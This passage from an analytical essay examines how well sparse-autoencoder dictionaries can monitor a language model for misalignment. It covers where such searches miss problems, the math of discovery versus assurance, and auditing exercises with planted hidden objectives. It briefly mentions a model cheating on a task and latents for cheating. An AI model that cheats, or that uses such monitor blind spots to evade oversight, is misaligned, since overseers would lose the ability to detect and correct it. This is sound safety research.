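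The system can miss problems at several points. The dictionary covers a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. The search is limited to concepts on the list, apart from latents the team noticed by chance. The filtering could also throw out a genuine case, but some filtering is unavoidable. If the team monitored 100 latents that varied independently, about 63% of ordinary transcripts would have at least one latent in the top 1% of its values.

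Anthropic's description of the method doesn't report the dictionary's reconstruction error or estimate how many of the model's concepts the dictionary covers. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary of the research by Kantamneni and colleagues, warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about, so that figure alone would not be enough to judge the dictionary.

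Anthropic bases its overall safety judgements on more than the dictionary. In an April 2026 risk report, it rated the overall risk from misaligned behaviour as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and listed monitoring, security controls and alignment assessments among its protections. When it announced Claude Mythos 5, it claimed that misaligned behaviour was low, based on an automated assessment of what the model did. Evidence from behaviour can also make a developer less confident. In September 2026, Anthropic reported greater uncertainty because of incidents during cybersecurity tests.

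### Finding a problem and ruling one out

The strongest reply to the four-premise argument is that a dictionary can be useful without being complete. Marks notes that many people valued dictionaries as a step towards "enumerative safety", which would need an accurate account of everything a model computes. He never expected that much, and thinks that if interpretability is going to be useful at all, it should already be useful when it is vague and approximate. The Mythos Preview transcripts support his view, because the team could read and judge each one for itself, and its conclusions didn't depend on what else the dictionary had missed.

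The reply is right about discovery (finding problems that exist), but it does not help with assurance (showing that problems are absent). Suppose a model has ten dangerous habits and a search has a 20% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The search has an 89% chance of finding at least one habit, so it is well worth doing, but its chance of finding all ten is about one in ten million.

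The value of an empty search can be calculated in the same way. If p is the probability that a model has a particular problem, and s is the chance that the search would find the problem if it were there, then the probability after a search that finds nothing is

p(1 − s) ÷ (1 − ps)

The table shows the result for a problem that initially has a 10% probability.

| Chance that the search would find the problem | Probability of the problem after finding nothing |
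|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

For s to be high, the dictionary must have a latent for the problem, but someone must also select that latent, the problem must occur in the transcripts the team samples, and the reviewers must not discard those transcripts. If each of these four conditions has an 80% chance of being met, given the ones before it, s is only 41%.

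The absence of active latents can still be good evidence, in some cases, that a problem is absent. When Mythos Preview wrote a search that revealed the answer to its task, no worrying latents were active, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had found the answer by accident. The inference is reasonable because latents for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active as soon as the answer appeared, so the dictionary could evidently detect cheating in that transcript. A researcher who has never seen a latent respond to the problem in question doesn't have this reason for confidence.

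Dictionaries also have limits as tools for discovery, because they are useful only if they find things that simpler methods would not. Smith and colleagues used latents to discover that only the harmless prompts in their early data contained questions, a flaw that could have misled their probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in other datasets, but showed that ordinary probes could find them too. Marks and colleagues had teams look for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Marks reports that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to using a dictionary.

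Exercises of this kind can also help with assurance. Researchers plant problems in a model and count how many a team finds with the dictionary, which gives a direct estimate of s. The estimate needs many trials. If a team found ten out of ten independently planted problems, the 95% lower limit on its chance of finding another problem of the same kind would be only 74%. The planted problems would also have to resemble the real ones, which is hard to arrange for a problem nobody has thought of.
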